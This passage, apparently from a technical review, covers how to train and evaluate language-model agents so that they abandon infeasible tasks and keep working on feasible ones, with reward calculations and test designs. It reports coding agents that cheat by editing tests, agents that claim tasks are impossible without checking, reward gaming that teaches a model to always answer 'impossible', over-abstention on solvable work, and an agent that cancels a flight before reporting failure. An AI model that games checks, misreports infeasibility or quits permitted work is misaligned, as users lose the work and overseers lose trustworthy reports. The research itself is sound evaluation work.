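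The two approaches can also work together. An alarm from a lightweight monitor could prompt the agent to check whether the task is feasible, instead of ending the run. A false alarm would then waste one check rather than end a run that would have succeeded, unless the interruption itself disrupted the agent, as the warnings did in the experiments of Vasudev and colleagues.

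## Training language model agents to use the stop action

The easiest way to get an agent to stop at the right time is to give it a stop action and explain when to use it, which already works well with some models. Fine-tuning on examples of good stops takes more effort. Reinforcement learning takes the most, and so far it has mainly refined what a model had already learned from examples.

### Offering an exit without a reward

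In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description, for example by requiring the same function call to return both 4 and 5, and then gave the tasks to coding agents. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, so it could pass only by cheating, perhaps by editing the tests or writing code that recognised the test inputs. On the contradictory version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks and o3 on 49%.

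The researchers then let the agent end the attempt by submitting a fixed phrase that flags the task for a human. They did not train the models to use the phrase. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly.

The prompt already included an instruction to stop and explain if the agent found a flawed test. But the software required a fixed number of turns and returned more feedback after each failed submission, so an agent that followed the instruction could not end the interaction. An instruction to stop may therefore do little until the software lets the agent stop. These tasks were also unusually easy to recognise as infeasible, because the agent could read the contradictory tests.

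The effect of the instructions depends on the model. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks in which a harmless request leaves out something important, such as which Alice Smith should get access to a house. One prompt only mentioned that the agent could quit. Another listed when it had to quit, for example when it could not rule out harmful consequences. On a safety scale from 0 to 3, the first prompt raised the average score by 0.17 and the second by 0.40.

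Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of the tasks with the first prompt and 72% with the second, and its safety score rose from the original 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit 1 of 144 tasks with the first prompt and 17 with the second. Llama 3.1 8B never quit with the second prompt, even though that prompt specified when it must quit.

Bonagiri and colleagues report that the second prompt lowered helpfulness, also scored from 0 to 3, by 0.03 on average, but that average includes several open-weight models that rarely quit. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 for the six proprietary models, which gained most in safety, and from 1.16 to 0.85 for GPT-4o. All the tasks were risky by design, so the study does not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

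### Improving the software around the model

*HERA* (Luo, Wen et al., 2026) measured how an instruction to abstain affects performance on feasible and infeasible tasks. It used 60 pairs of tasks with the same request, where a change to the environment makes one of the two infeasible. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna stopped correctly on 41 of the infeasible tasks, up from 37, but completed only 38 of the feasible ones, down from 41. The instruction mostly made the agent more willing to stop, but not much better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones.

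They then kept the model fixed and had a language model repeatedly rewrite the software around it, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In each round, the system created five new pairs of tasks aimed at the agent's current weaknesses. It used a new batch only if the agent failed to stop on at least two of the five infeasible tasks. A rewrite replaced the previous version only if, on separate validation tasks, it increased the number of correct stops or the number of pairs in which the agent handled both tasks correctly, without lowering either.

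| Version of the agent | Correct stops | Feasible tasks completed | Both tasks in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Instruction to abstain | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Software rewritten, original tasks only | 76.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Software rewritten, new tasks based on the basic agent's failures | 78.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| Software rewritten, new tasks in every round | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

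The rewritten software improved results on both kinds of task. It is less clear that the new tasks need to be based on the agent's latest weaknesses, because tasks based only on the basic agent's failures produced two more pairs that were fully correct.

Many of the changes made the agent check more before it acted or gave up. One rewrite added a step that separates problems the agent can still solve from those that justify stopping, and later rewrites made the agent compare conflicting sources and verify permissions. Because of these checks, the final software typically used 3.3 times as many tokens and cost twice as much to run across 14 models. Without further changes, it also raised the rate of correct stops on 19 other models by an average of 15.3 percentage points. For Mistral Large 3, however, the rate rose only from 7% to 17%, so some models probably need training as well.

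### Learning from pairs that differ in one detail

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Successful runs that ended at a good moment can serve as examples of stopping, but if good stops usually come late, the model may learn to stop whenever a conversation is long. To prevent this, *CaRT* uses pairs of almost identical examples, one in which the model should stop and one in which it should continue.

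The main application is medical diagnosis. A simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and after each answer a separate model with three billion parameters decides whether there is enough information for a diagnosis. The researchers built its training examples in four steps:

1. They cut each conversation off after every answer and had another model attempt the diagnosis 50 times, which gave a success rate at each point.
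2. They looked for points where a single question had raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labeled these "terminate".
3. They had GPT-4o replace that last question with a different one until the success rate was below 30%, and labeled the altered conversation "continue".
4. They had GPT-4o write an explanation for each decision, which the model learned to produce before deciding.

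This produced about 1,950 examples, half of them labeled "terminate". The researchers then added earlier points from the conversations, all labeled "continue", which raised the total to 4,780 examples and the share labeled "continue" to 80%.

The resulting *CaRT* model stopped at better moments than the original model or one fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary examples. The model fine-tuned on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, regardless of its content, whereas models trained on the pairs became more likely to stop when the decisive answer arrived. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, the *CaRT* model still beat a rule that stops after a fixed number of questions, though by a smaller margin. The original model and the one fine-tuned on ordinary examples both did worse than that rule.

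Most of the improvement came from the pairs. On 102 test conversations, half of them altered as in step 3, the original model made the right decision 57% of the time, and a model trained on pairs without explanations did so 85% of the time. Adding explanations lowered this to 66%, although it improved performance in the main comparison. The researchers suspect that the model trained without explanations had overfit to the form of these examples. A simple classifier could read the right decision from the internal activations more reliably when training had included explanations (77% against 65%), but this test used only about 30 conversations, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

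They also tried reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, rewarding each correct decision with +1 and each wrong one with −1. Performance stayed strong, but the model tended to let conversations run longer. The extra training did not improve performance on mathematics problems, where the model decides when to stop reasoning.

This method teaches a model to stop when it is ready to answer, not when the task is infeasible. The researchers excluded conversations whose success rate never reached 10% from the evaluation, and those are the cases closest to infeasible tasks. The pairs could still be adapted to teach a model to stop on infeasible tasks. For example, a coding agent might fail to open a repository in both runs of a pair, with an error message in one run that it must sign in first and in the other that the owner has deleted the only copy. If the runs are otherwise identical, the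 model has to learn from the message rather than from the length of the run or the number of errors.

### Training a model to recognise a failing run

The stopping policy in *BAGEN* involves no training. At every turn of a recorded run, the researchers asked the model that had produced the run to estimate the remaining budget or declare the task impossible. They counted the run as stopped at the first turn where the model declared the task impossible.

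The overall savings of 28–64% given earlier varied widely between tasks. On SWE-bench, the policy saved 7–51% of the tokens in failed runs, with no false alarms in the sample. In Warehouse, a simulated supply business, it saved 42–91% but produced nearly all the false alarms, including 176 of the 183 for GPT-5.2. Each Warehouse run had ten checks, so those 176 alarms must have affected at least 18 of the 64 runs that would have met their targets. Developers therefore need the false-abort rate for each kind of task, because the average can be low even when the policy would stop more than a quarter of the successful runs on one of them.

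The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these judgments in the puzzle game Sokoban, using fine-tuning on 794 examples and reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model earned 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible". If the run was going to succeed, it earned up to 1.8 for a narrow range that contained the true remaining budget, and nothing for "impossible". The table shows representative results on 380 test positions, half from each group.

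| Training | Correct when the run succeeds | Correct when it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 4.7% | 0.021 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0% | 100% | 0.100 |
| Fine-tuning only | 93.7% | 86.8% | 0.277 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 87.9% | 0.289 |

With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. The researchers had kept the reward for that answer small to prevent this. But the untrained model estimated budgets so poorly that it earned only 0.021 on average, while always answering "impossible" earns 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, nearly five times as much. A stop action carries the same risk, because a bonus for stopping that is small relative to the reward for success can still exceed what a weak agent earns by attempting the task.

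Reward alone can sometimes teach the yes-or-no feasibility judgment. In one faulty run, the model gave single numbers instead of ranges, yet it classified 90.5% of the positions correctly. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning slightly improved the budget estimates but not the feasibility judgments. In the example in the table, the model became somewhat more likely to judge a run infeasible when it would have succeeded.

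The training also transferred poorly between tasks. A model trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17–36% of its reward. On SWE-bench itself, a trained model judged feasibility correctly just 29% of the time, partly because nearly half its answers were in the wrong format. The models judged whether a recorded run would succeed within its budget, so "impossible" often describes a feasible task that the agent was failing.

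### Rewarding stops that training can verify

A stop is easier to reward fairly if training can check immediately whether it was right. *ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that keep reasoning after they have found the answer. The model can propose to stop by writing a special marker, and training then makes it answer immediately. If the answer is correct, the attempt ends; otherwise, the model continues reasoning as though it had not made the proposal.

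To prepare the fine-tuning data, the researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and forced it to answer. Where that answer already matched the final one, they inserted the marker, up to five times per problem. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving half of the reward for a correct answer, a quarter for stopping early and a quarter for using the marker in the right format. They rewarded early stopping only when the stop was verified. After training, a proposed stop takes effect only if a small separate classifier confirms it.

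Average length was 1,290 tokens across two sets of medical questions and two of mathematics problems, compared with 4,799 for a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 74.2% compared with 74.9%. Most of the reduction in length came before the stop was rewarded, since the fine-tuned model already averaged about 1,790 tokens. In mathematics, length fell proportionally more on MATH-500, from 3,962 tokens to 635, than on the AIME competition problems, from 9,871 to 3,788. MATH-500 had also supplied problems for the fine-tuning.

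Wang and colleagues can verify a stop because they know the right answer. When an agent gives up on a task, there is no answer to check, but a similar method might work in a simulated environment. The trainer could copy the environment at the point where the agent stops and let the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeds, the stop was a false abort. A failure is less informative because the task may still have been feasible, so this method would supplement a feasibility label but could not replace it.

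### Mixing feasible and infeasible tasks

An agent must encounter impossible tasks in training to learn to recognize them. In *Bench2Robust*, a customer-service agent trains on three kinds of episode. In the first, tools fail at random but retrying can work. In the second, one tool is blocked throughout and the agent must find another route. In the third, every route is blocked and the right response is to hand the task over. Training starts with mostly the first kind and gradually adds the others.

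Handing over earns no reward because the designers feared that a reward would encourage the agent to stop too early. On new solvable tasks with failing tools, training raised the success rate from 20.1% to 26.4%. Without tool failures, the rate stayed at about 64%, so practising on blocked tasks did not noticeably harm ordinary work. But the main evaluation covers only tasks that the agent can complete, so these results do not show whether it learned to stop on tasks it cannot complete.

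None of the four training studies in this section rewards an agent for reporting, while working on a task, that the task is infeasible. *BAGEN* rewards a model for answering "impossible", but that model judges recorded runs. The BAPO search agent described earlier earns a reward for answering "I don't know", but the reward depends on whether its own attempts failed, not on whether the question has an answer. Luo and colleagues cite other work that trains tool-using agents to decide when to act and when to refuse.

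Agents that operate a computer already have a stop action. In *OS-MAP* (2025), a set of everyday desktop tasks, the agent ends an attempt by choosing DONE or FAIL, and receives 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't. To train the agent on a mix of tasks, a developer would add infeasible ones and reward FAIL only on those.

Researchers can now produce suitable tasks automatically. Luo and colleagues start with a task that a solver has completed, change the environment, and have a separate reviewer look for any other way to complete it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, and three people who checked a sample judged 94–98% of the pairs to be well designed. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* removes essential tools. People confirmed that about 94% of a sample of 283 altered tasks were infeasible, so about 6% of the labels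 would be wrong.

The reward must also account for what the agent did before it stopped. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a traveller's flight, find that they can't book the replacement, and only then report the problem. A checker that reads only the final message would count this as a correct stop. For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues therefore count a stop as correct only if the agent has not already taken the critical action.

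### An action the agent never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the actions an agent takes, so if the agent never stops during training, the stop reward has no effect, whatever its size. Bonagiri and colleagues found that GPT-5 quit just 0.7% of tasks when the prompt only mentioned the option. If that rate applied to every task, about 5% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one quit. With explicit instructions, GPT-5 quit 11.8% of tasks, and at that rate 63% of groups would contain one.

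Learning is also slow when the action is rare. Suppose that only stopping earns a reward, b, and that the agent stops with probability q. In the simplest kind of training, the average push towards stopping is proportional to

q(1 − q)b.

It is about 15 times as strong at q = 0.118 as at q = 0.007. Raising the reward could make up the difference but would also strengthen the agent's incentive to stop on feasible tasks.

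A better remedy is to make the agent try the action more often before relying on reward. Fine-tuning on examples does this, which may be partly why *BAGEN* needed it. Instructions during training can also do this. *Bench2Robust* added a text to the prompt that listed alternative tools, past recovery rates and rules for when to retry or hand over, because its agent rarely recovered from failures on its own. The agent did not fully absorb this advice. After training, it completed 40.8% of the tasks with failing tools when the text was still in the prompt, but only 26.4% when it was removed. The untrained agent completed 36.9% with the text, more than the trained agent did without it.

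Rewards added for other purposes can also discourage stopping. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) gives a small bonus to attempts that follow the required format but reach a wrong answer, so that the model can still learn from groups of attempts that all fail. On an infeasible task, such a bonus would give a wrong answer more reward than stopping, if stopping earns no reward.

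### Rewards compared within a group

Many training methods, as described earlier, compare each attempt's reward with the average of its group. Suppose an agent tries a feasible task eight times, succeeding once, stopping once and failing six times. Success earns 1, failure earns 0 and every stop earns 0.3. The average is 1.3/8 = 0.1625, so the stop has an advantage of

0.3 − 0.1625 = +0.1375,

and training makes stopping more likely on a task that the agent can do. If the stop earns 0 because the task was feasible, the average is 0.125 and the advantage is −0.125.

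More generally, if one attempt in a group of G stops and earns b, and a share p of the others succeed, the stop has an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) × (b − p).

A fixed bonus therefore encourages stopping whenever the share of other attempts that succeed is below b. In the example, one of the other seven succeeded, and 14% is below 30%. If five had succeeded, the stop's advantage would have been −0.3625. The agent would learn to persist with easy tasks and abandon hard ones, with the same threshold that a fixed bonus creates without groups.

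Some methods also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which makes the problem worse. If one attempt stops and the other seven fail, making the bonus tiny does not help, because the stop has a normalised advantage of √7, or about 2.6, whether the bonus is 0.3 or 0.01.

These groups are common on hard feasible tasks. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, seven attempts all fail with probability 0.9⁷ = 0.48. With a bonus of 0.01, stopping has an average advantage of −0.08 without normalisation. With normalisation, the average is about +1.0, because the large positive values from groups without a success outweigh the negative values from the rest. Training would then teach the agent to stop, even though trying earns ten times as much on average.

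A stop reward of exactly zero on feasible tasks avoids this. When no attempt succeeds, all the rewards are equal and training changes nothing, and when at least one does, stopping has a negative advantage. Normalisation helps on infeasible tasks because it gives a correct stop a large advantage even if its reward is small. But it also magnifies a small penalty for wrong stops, which can train an agent to keep working on feasible tasks that are beyond its ability.

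Even a label-conditional reward cannot correct an agent that already stops on every attempt. On a feasible task, all eight attempts in the group earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training does not make the agent more likely to try again. One possible safeguard is to withhold the stop action from two of the eight attempts. A success in either of those two would make stopping less likely.

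## Testing whether a trained agent stops for the right reasons

A trained agent can stop on most infeasible tasks without having learned to recognise them. It may stop on every task, after a set number of steps, or whenever a task looks hard. A high stop rate does not rule out any of these behaviours, so a developer needs several tests. Starting with the tests that need the fewest resources makes sense, because an agent that fails them needs more training before the others are worth running.

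### Stopping at once

Before testing the agent, a developer should measure how an agent that does nothing scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with an automatic checker. In some tasks, such as those where the agent should refuse a refund, the right response leaves the database unchanged, so the checker can't distinguish a correct refusal from no work at all. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found five such tasks among the 115 in the retail test set. An agent trained on these tasks would be rewarded for stopping immediately, and testing it on them would not reveal the problem.

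Matched pairs of feasible and infeasible tasks expose this failure. An agent that always stops gets every infeasible task right but never handles both tasks in a pair correctly. With the basic software that Luo and colleagues used, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both stopped correctly on 71.7% of the infeasible tasks, but Grok handled both tasks correctly in 60.0% of the pairs and Gemini in 43.3%. The paired score does not show why an agent failed a feasible task, so a tester should count the tasks it abandoned separately from those it attempted and got wrong.

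### Stopping at a fixed step

An agent may learn to stop when a run gets long, regardless of what has happened in it. To check for this, a tester can find the fixed stopping step that earns the most reward on one set of tasks, then compare the agent with that rule on another set. If the agent earns no more reward than the fixed rule, the comparison gives no evidence that the agent's reading of the task helps it decide when to stop. The step-count baseline for monitors and the option-critic agents that end their options at every step serve the same purpose.

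*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control for a related decision. Its system chooses how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent before the agent starts work, rather than whether to abandon a task. Too few tools make the task impossible, and each extra tool has a cost. On 67 retail tasks with equal tool costs, the learned rule had an average payoff of 0.400, compared with 0.277 for giving every task the same number of tools. With unequal costs, the learned rule and the constant were practically tied on airline tasks (0.483 and 0.484) and telecom tasks (−0.001 and −0.006). A learned rule can therefore be clearly useful in one domain and no better than a constant in another.

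### Never stopping

A test needs infeasible tasks to show that an agent never gives up, because an agent that uses its whole budget on a feasible task may just be slow. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unresolved runs ran out of time and 19% ended because the agent stopped too soon, but the timeouts alone do not show that the agents in those runs should have stopped.

The infeasible tasks should resemble the agent's real work. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued on 29% of the infeasible tasks from a function-calling collection but on 99% of those from τ-bench, where the agent has to hold a longer conversation and keep track of a changing database.

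Long failed attempts are another possible sign of too much persistence. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study measured people's attempts in seconds and models' attempts in tokens, so it compared each group's failures with its own successes on the same problem. On visual puzzles, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The differences went in the same directions on questions about everyday physical and social situations, though the human difference was small and uncertain.

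Results on a third task, relational reasoning, were mixed. When Wang analysed the two groups separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both. The groups differed only in a joint analysis of the problems they shared. Each model made five to eight errors, so the evidence is weak.

The puzzle results fit the idea that people give up when they see no way forward, though not everyone gave up at that point. Among failed human attempts, the median number of edits to the puzzle grid was 16 in the quickest quarter and 79 in the slowest. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the data can't show whether a given model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same puzzle.

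Long failures are not necessarily wasteful, because the same persistence may produce successes on other attempts. Wang proposes testing this by giving the same model randomly chosen budgets on the same problem and measuring how often it succeeds with each. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time with either 40 or 100 steps, the last 60 steps don't improve its chances. If the success rate keeps rising with the budget, shorter runs would lose some successes. Ideally, stop training would shorten failed runs without lowering the success rate.

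### Weighing late stops against early ones

An agent that stops too late wastes some work, while one that stops too early can lose a whole success. Counting wrong decisions treats these errors alike. Feng and colleagues instead weight each decision by what it cost. At each point, let

Δ = payoff of stopping now − best payoff from any later stopping point.

Stopping is right when Δ is zero or positive, and continuing is right when it is negative. The regret of a run is the best payoff available from the start minus the payoff the agent actually received. Feng and colleagues prove that

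regret = sum of |Δ| over the wrong decisions,

where the sum covers every decision up to and including the stop.

The formula also works for a run of up to three steps in which the agent can abandon the task. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1, success gives a reward of 1, and stopping gives a reward of 0.5 if the task is infeasible and 0 if it is feasible. On the feasible task, the agent succeeds at the third step.

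| Run ends after | Infeasible task | Feasible task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 step | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 steps | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 3 steps | 0.2 | 0.7 |

On the infeasible task, one agent wrongly continues three times before it stops. Each mistake adds 0.1 to its regret, for a total of 0.3, which is also the difference between 0.5 and 0.2. On the feasible task, another agent correctly continues twice and then gives up with one step to go. At that point Δ is −0.2 − 0.7 = −0.9, so this single mistake gives it a regret of 0.9. The first agent's regret is a third of the second's, even though all three of its decisions to continue were wrong and the second agent made only one mistake.

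Agents with the same possible payoffs have the same best payoff on a task, so ranking them by regret gives the same order as ranking them by average reward. Decomposing the regret also shows where the loss occurs, for example in a few early stops that each lose a lot of reward or in many delays that each lose a little.

Regret also relies on hindsight. An agent that spends one step checking its tools on the infeasible task has a regret of 0.1, even though the check was sensible, so zero regret is an unreasonable target. Feng and colleagues show that a rule with limited information should use the expected value of Δ given the available observations.

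### Letting the same run continue

Feng and colleagues could calculate the payoff of every stopping point from their records. When an agent abandons a task, however, the payoff of continuing is unknown, and comparing the abandoned run with runs that continued can be misleading.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows how this happens with reasoning models on mathematics problems. In a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 4.4 percentage points as they grew from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, even though accuracy rose by 20.0 points when the researchers followed the same attempts over time. The easier problems had finished early and left the group, which lowered the average by 24.4 points and made longer reasoning appear harmful.

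A forecast of the final result is not enough to judge whether an agent should stop, because it leaves out the agent's chance of being right if it answers now. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two attempts each have a 50% chance of finishing with the right answer. Stopping immediately would raise that chance to 75% for the first attempt but lower it to 25% for the second.

Zhou and colleagues compared stopping and continuing from the same point. They found 379 points where a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, already had the correct answer, and generated four continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the correct answer in 348 of the 379 cases, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even a perfect stopping rule with access to the answers would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for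 this model and 2.5 for the larger one, though it would have saved 39% of the tokens. The experiments cover only mathematics and models with up to eight billion parameters, and continuing may do more damage when an agent can delete files or send messages.

For an agent that gives up, the tester already knows the stop reward and only has to measure the value of continuing. The tester can do this by copying the environment, as suggested earlier for training, and running several continuations with the stop action removed. A single stop is hard to judge this way, because if the run still has a 20% chance of success, four continuations will all fail 41% of the time. Even after ten failures, the chance of success could plausibly be as high as 26%. Averaging over many stops gives a more useful estimate of the false-abort rate. An agent that has decided a task is impossible may also make little effort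 when forced to continue, so it would help to continue some runs with a version of the agent from before it was trained to stop.

### Quitting hard but feasible tasks

This test is most informative on tasks that are very hard but known to be feasible. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that every agent had failed. Of these, 78 had a working reference solution and no visible fault in the set-up. A developer who labelled all 125 infeasible would have been wrong about at least 62% of them. If an agent stops on tasks like those 78 as often as on infeasible ones, it is responding to difficulty.

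When restoring a run is impractical, the next best option is to compare it with matched runs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied agents that worked for hours on engineering tasks and could submit improved versions as they went. Whenever an agent stopped early, the researchers looked for runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point and were still working. Those runs gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on one collection of tasks and 7.2 on another. Most of the agents that stopped early were declaring success rather than giving up, but either kind of stop can be premature.

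Zheng and colleagues also found that agents tended to stop just after submitting work, even when the submission had not improved their score. When the researchers controlled for this tendency, neither recent progress nor the current score predicted when agents would stop. The same analysis could show whether a stop action depends on evidence that the task is infeasible or on some routine event, such as an error message.

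A penalty for stopping on feasible tasks can reduce this failure. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model trained without such a penalty refused many more answerable questions. A penalty of 1 gave fewer false refusals and higher accuracy than a penalty of 0.5.

### Claiming infeasibility without checking

An agent can stop on the right task by guessing. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses part of this problem with 267 impossible travel requests. Each request names something that does not exist, needs a direct flight that nobody operates, or has a budget below the cheapest possible trip. A fixed program independently uses the database to work out the cause, and a refusal scores only if it names that cause. GPT-5.6 named the right cause on 97.0% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 15 models did so on 23.2%.

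An agent can name the right cause without having looked for it. The three causes are equally common, so an agent that always blamed a missing hotel or attraction would score 33% on these tasks without searching. Two of the 15 models scored lower than that.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tests a stricter requirement, called evidence-carrying termination. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, a contract lists the items the answer must contain and the calculations the agent may use.
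2. During the run, software keeps a receipt for each tool call, which records the result, whether the call succeeded, and what entity and dates it covers.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that links every item in its answer to receipts and a permitted calculation.
4. A fixed program checks the receipts and repeats the calculations. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the agent has to continue.

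Liu built 48 data-lookup and calculation tasks and introduced eight kinds of fault into each, such as a result for the wrong date or a reference to a tool call that never happened. On the 36 tasks reserved for testing, the program accepted all 36 sound endings and none of the 288 faulty ones. A stopping check from an existing agent system accepted 252 of the faulty endings. A language model that read the whole record accepted 56 of the faulty endings and rejected 18 of the sound ones. Liu designed the faults to match the rules that the program checks, which makes its perfect score less impressive.

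A second experiment, in which agents worked live on new tasks, is better evidence. When the work was unfinished at the start, agents with the existing system's full controller stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs, while agents that needed a certificate never did. The requirement did not noticeably reduce finished work, with 97 supported completions in 132 runs compared with 92. It added an average of 0.9 decision turns and about 4,650 tokens per run.

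The method certifies claims that a task is complete, but not claims that it is infeasible. In one group of tasks, the agent can finish by showing that every required lookup returned no data. This is close to certifying infeasibility, but it covers only those lookups, whereas a claim of infeasibility covers every permitted sequence of actions. Liu leaves the decision that an agent is stuck to a separate rule, and notes that a rejected certificate does not prove that recovery is impossible.

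When an agent gives a specific cause for refusing, a developer could combine the two methods and require it to cite the tool result that establishes that cause. The list of available tools is enough to show that a payment tool is missing. An inadequate budget is much harder to prove, because the agent has to show that no combination fits within it. When such proof is impractical, a truthful agent can report what it tried and say that it found no solution, without claiming that none exists.

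### Varying the reward and changing the task

Raising the stop reward should make the agent give up on more tasks, starting with those where its chance of success is lowest. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows why a tester has to check which tasks the agent gives up on. It describes a small model trained on school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70% of the time, so answering every question breaks even at a penalty of 2.34. At 0.8 times that penalty, the model abstained on 3% of problems. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The reward changed how often the model abstained, but the model did not learn to keep answering the problems it could solve.

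Developers should train separate copies of an agent with different stop rewards, because stating a different reward in the prompt is a weaker test. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, offering "I abstain" as a reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% then changed the rate by less than one percentage point. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that models trained separately with different penalties differed much more than a single model told about different penalties in its prompt. If an agent abandons a task for a small stop reward, it should normally also abandon it for a larger one. Frequent reversals suggest that something other than the reward is driving the decision.

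Changing the task midway tests whether the agent responds to new evidence. Researchers have moved the goal partway through an experiment to see whether an agent would drop options that no longer helped. To test a stop action, a tester could take a task that is infeasible because a tool is missing, copy the run partway through, and restore the tool in only one copy. The agent should continue in that copy and stop in the other. If it stops equally often in both, its decision does not depend on whether the task is feasible. The agent must be able to see that the tool has been restored, because otherwise any difference between the copies would be due to chance.

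An agent can also make a task infeasible through its own actions. In one puzzle in *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), the player moves screws between holes to release boards, and loses when no hole is empty. An agent that started from a solvable position filled the holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. A label based on the starting position, which is the safer choice for training, would still be "feasible". Testers could use a second label, based on the current position, to check whether the agent recognises that it is stuck.

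The remedies in the table come from the training and reward studies. Fixing one failure can cause the opposite failure, so a developer should repeat all the tests after applying a remedy.

| Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Matched feasible and infeasible tasks | Pay only for correct stops, and withhold the stop action in some training attempts |
| Stops at a fixed step | Comparison with the best fixed stopping step | Train on pairs of runs that differ in one detail |
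| Never stops | Infeasible tasks like the agent's real work | Fine-tune on good stops, then reward them |
| Quits hard but feasible tasks | Continuing the same run without the stop action | Penalise stops on feasible tasks |
| Claims infeasibility without checking | A required cause and supporting tool result | Reward only stops with accepted evidence |
| Ignores new evidence | A change to the task midway | Train on tasks whose feasibility changes |
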